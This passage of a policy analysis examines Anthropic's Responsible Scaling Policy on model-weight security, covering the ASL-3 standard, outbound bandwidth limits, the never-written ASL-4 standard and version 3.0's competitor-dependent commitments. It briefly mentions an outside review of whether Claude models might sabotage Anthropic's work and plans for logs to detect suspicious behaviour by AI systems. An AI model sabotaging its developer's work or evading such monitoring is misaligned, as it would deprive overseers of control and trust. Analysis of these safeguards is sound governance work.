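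Hatfield-Dodds's claim is weaker for security than for dangerous capabilities, because penetration testers and security auditors had existed for decades and Anthropic expected to hire outside experts to test its defences. Still, an ordinary security auditor can confirm that a company has certain controls and that they work, but no accepted test shows that a well-funded criminal group would fail to steal the weights. That difficulty explains why Anthropic didn't promise a certificate, but not why it promised only to plan audits when it could have committed to commissioning independent attacks and publishing a summary of the results.

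Later events support Barnes. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had received in any earlier evaluation, to check a pilot report on whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) reviewed the evidence, most of which was also in the public version of the report, and agreed that the risk was very low. The review showed that an outside body could examine a broad safety argument, something Hatfield-Dodds had doubted about a year earlier, though it did not test protection against theft.

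Anthropic has since expanded the role of outside review in the policy. From April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request external review of the company's Risk Reports, which describe the risks of its models and the measures against them, and had to approve the reviewers. The approval requirement reduces the risk that Anthropic picks a friendly reviewer. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that different reviewers could examine different unredacted sections, as long as every section had at least one outside reviewer. Splitting the work makes it easier to find qualified people for each subject, but it could leave no outsider able to judge the whole argument.

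### The test of practice

When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it reported that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold model weights. This limit is the best evidence that the flexibility was justified, because Anthropic had not named it in either the 2023 themes or the 2024 plan.

Limiting outbound bandwidth helps protect model weights because they are large. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. The text a model sends to users is small by comparison, so a company can tighten the limit considerably before it interferes with ordinary use. Security staff then have days to notice the unusual traffic, even if the attacker has already broken into the system. The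 limit is less effective against a thief who can compress the weights, raise the limit or carry away a physical copy.

Anthropic could still have adopted this measure under the 2023 policy, since nothing in the list prevented it from doing more. RAND had already recommended physical limits on outgoing bandwidth in 2024, in the report that Anthropic's standard cites as guidance. The example shows that completing every item on the list would not have been enough. To show that a fixed list would have done harm, Anthropic would need to identify a required measure that wasted time or money, and it has not published an example.

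In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky credited the policy with driving work on limits to outbound data, but worried that Anthropic had neglected more basic security. A deadline can have both effects, because staff who must justify a new security level by a certain date will concentrate on the controls that help them make that case and may put off routine maintenance.

Anthropic might have reduced this problem by keeping a short list of basic measures alongside the flexible criteria. The ASL-2 standard already included many of these measures, such as software updates, restricted storage for weights and access tied to each person's job, so Anthropic could have required new evidence on them before it claimed ASL-3. A clearer aim would also have helped, because the uncertainty about insiders may have taken up time that the company could have used for the basics.

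## What was promised for ASL-4, and what became of it?

The ASL-3 Security Standard did not cover targeted attacks by states, which Anthropic intended to address at the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic never wrote an ASL-4 Security Standard. By 2025 it required protection against states for one class of model, but in 2026 it turned that requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry.

### The sketch of 2023

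In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic guessed at what ASL-4 security might involve. Anthropic's systems would have to be more secure than those of the strongest technology companies then. Stealing the model would have to be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees and the model helped the thieves. Anthropic's examples included the secure rooms where US agencies handle classified material, software protection fit for top-secret information, and confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it. Hired testers would get access to privileged internal accounts, and outside auditors would verify the measures.

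Anthropic expected this to take new security research and several years of planning. It also warned that its ideas about higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version, so the sketch did not commit it to anything.

Two other parts of the 2023 policy were binding. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It also promised to pause whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the pause as a commitment.

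### What version 2.0 committed to

In October 2024, Anthropic expected, but did not promise, to require protection against state-level theft for models that could automate AI research, especially if they dramatically accelerated AI progress. Only the ASL-3 standard was a firm requirement. Anthropic did not call the higher standard ASL-4 or describe any measures in it.

It did commit to four pieces of preparation:

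- adding the capability thresholds for ASL-4 to the policy
- testing any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it
- specifying the safeguards for AI research in more detail once a model reached the software engineering checkpoint
- strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for ASL-4

Anthropic had committed to testing models before deployment and needed the thresholds to run the test, so it had to define them before deploying. It set no deadline for its commitment to strengthen protections against insiders, and it did not say how much stronger those protections had to become.

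### The thresholds of March 2025

Anthropic published the new thresholds in version 2.1, a little over seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. The labels are confusing, because the number in a threshold's name does not always match the ASL Standard it calls for:

- **CBRN-4**, substantial help for a state's weapons programme: Anthropic expected to require the ASL-4 Security Standard.
- **AI R&D-4**, automating an entry-level researcher: Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard.
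- **AI R&D-5**, dramatically accelerating AI progress: Anthropic required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard and thought it might need more.

This was a stronger commitment than in 2024 for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, because protection against states became a requirement. The commitment was weaker for a model that could only replace an entry-level researcher, since Anthropic had expected such a model to need state-level security too and now required only ASL-3.

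Anthropic said only that the ASL-4 Security Standard would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. It planned to explain in a later update what ASL-4 involved. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. The explanation of ASL-4 never appeared. Version 2.2 changed only the treatment of insiders under ASL-3, and version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme.

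### Did Anthropic define ASL-4 in time?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The company replied that it had published the thresholds.

The 2023 text supports both sides. In its overview, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, in a passage about defining levels together with their safety measures. If the promised definition included those measures, Anthropic broke the promise, because nobody outside the company has seen an ASL-4 Security Standard. In the detailed commitments, it promised only a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and a protocol for detecting warning signs. The thresholds of March 2025 provide the definition but not the protocol, since Anthropic had stopped writing specific tests into the policy in 2024.

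Timing is also a problem for Anthropic's reply. The 2023 deadline fell at the point in training when a model first triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic may have trained much of Claude Opus 4 before it published the thresholds, though the policies do not give the dates. By then version 2.0 was in force, which required the thresholds only before deployment, and Anthropic met that later deadline.

Anthropic says in the changelog to version 3.0 that it decided in March 2025 to drop the 2023 promise. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining the next level each time would add needless complexity. This is a fair point about capabilities, since a model might become excellent at AI research long before it could help a weapons programme, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left the security standard unwritten. Two of the new thresholds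 pointed to the same ASL-4 Security Standard, so a single description would have covered both. Without that description, outsiders could not measure Anthropic's progress on work that it had expected to take years.

### State-level security in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic described the second set as ambitious and declined to commit to following it unilaterally. The table compares Version 3.0's security provisions with those of March 2025.

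| What the model can do | Version 2.1 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beginners make weapons | ASL-3 Security Standard required | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make new weapons | ASL-4 Security Standard expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
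| Automate an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 Security Standard required | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard required | Research into stronger security, and central logs of AI development | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

RAND's SL4 security level is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading cyber powers. For a model that could transform AI research, Anthropic therefore went from requiring protection against states to promising research on how to achieve that protection. It calls this research "moonshot R&D for security" and reported in April 2026 that it had launched the projects. The planned logs would help Anthropic spot suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, which continues part of the 2024 promise on insiders.

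Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to the world depends on all the leading developers. If one of them paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

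The argument applies well to theft when several companies have similar models. A government can steal from whichever company is easiest to break into, so one company's costly defences do little to stop it from getting the technology. The argument applies poorly when Anthropic's model is clearly the best, because a government then has a particular reason to steal that one.

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic added that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's finding that SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. That finding does not fully support Anthropic's argument, because the minimum it had set in version 2.1 was protection against state-level theft, which is closer to SL4 than SL5. Anthropic did think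 in 2025 that it might need to go beyond the minimum, and a state might well give top priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research. But by the same reasoning, SL4 would be too low a level to recommend for the industry.

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic could not have achieved state-proof security soon enough without a long pause. That may well be right, since Anthropic had foreseen years of preparation. But in 2023 it had promised to pause if its security fell behind. His argument shows that keeping this promise would have required a great sacrifice. Whether Anthropic should have kept it anyway depends on how much a pause would have achieved while competitors continued.

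Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards that were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing the requirement was more honest, because an easy standard would have let Anthropic claim continuity while protecting very little.

The change was still a withdrawal, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it made the change before it considered any model to have reached the higher levels.

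Anthropic may have been close to triggering the requirement for state-level security. Two weeks before version 3.0, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, but under the old rules Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed any threshold that it could not rule out. Similar doubts about AI R&D-5 would therefore have triggered the state-level requirement.

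### From a footnote to the main rule

Anthropic became more willing to let competitors' behaviour affect its safeguards with each major version of the policy. In 2023, to avoid a race to the bottom, it measured the danger of its models against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, so a competitor's dangerous model could not justify releasing one of its own. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and it would consult governments first.

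By October 2024, a footnote in the policy let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a competitor's poor safeguards put the world at serious risk. Anthropic attached the footnote to the rules for changing the policy, so a reduction would presumably have needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The safeguards applied unless Anthropic justified an exception.

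In version 3.0, Anthropic reversed the default for its most capable models, broadly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. It commits to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, and will wait for one as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
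- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection before going ahead.

Neither commitment applies if one careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how well its competitors protect their models, which it expects to happen often. A competitor no longer has to pose a serious risk to the world before Anthropic can proceed without state-level security.

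The approval process became stricter in one respect. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. In 2024 the trust would only have had a right to be consulted. In such a case, Anthropic must also describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to encourage regulation.

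### What remains of the ASL-3 standard

In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic still promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including security, for models that could help beginners make chemical or biological weapons. It may change specific measures but says the replacements will be at least as robust. It names several protections against misuse, including classifiers that block dangerous answers, but describes the security measures only as "a number of noteworthy security controls".

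When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed the section defining the ASL-3 Security Standard, including the lists of attackers and the four criteria. It kept the term "ASL" for the protections that existing models have, but stopped using numbered levels to define what future models will need, because it had found specific lists of controls too rigid. Anthropic now promises to keep its protections from getting worse, instead of having to meet a defined standard. Outsiders can't check this from the policy, because it doesn't describe the current protections in detail.

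Such an account would have to come from the Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to keeping its practices in line with what these reports describe, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. It also said it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. This is less strict than the promise to maintain equally robust measures, which a footnote describes as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Version 3.0 also has no equivalent of the 2024 rules under which Anthropic would delete weights it could not protect and pause the training of comparable models. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified only that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

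Later revisions left SL4 as a recommendation but changed which models it covers. Version 3.0 had already widened the weapons threshold from state programmes to expert-backed teams in general. Since May 2026 the threshold has covered models that could give a well-resourced team the expertise of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. The AI research threshold now covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the change. In October 2024 Anthropic had expected to need state-level security for a model that could replace one entry-level researcher.
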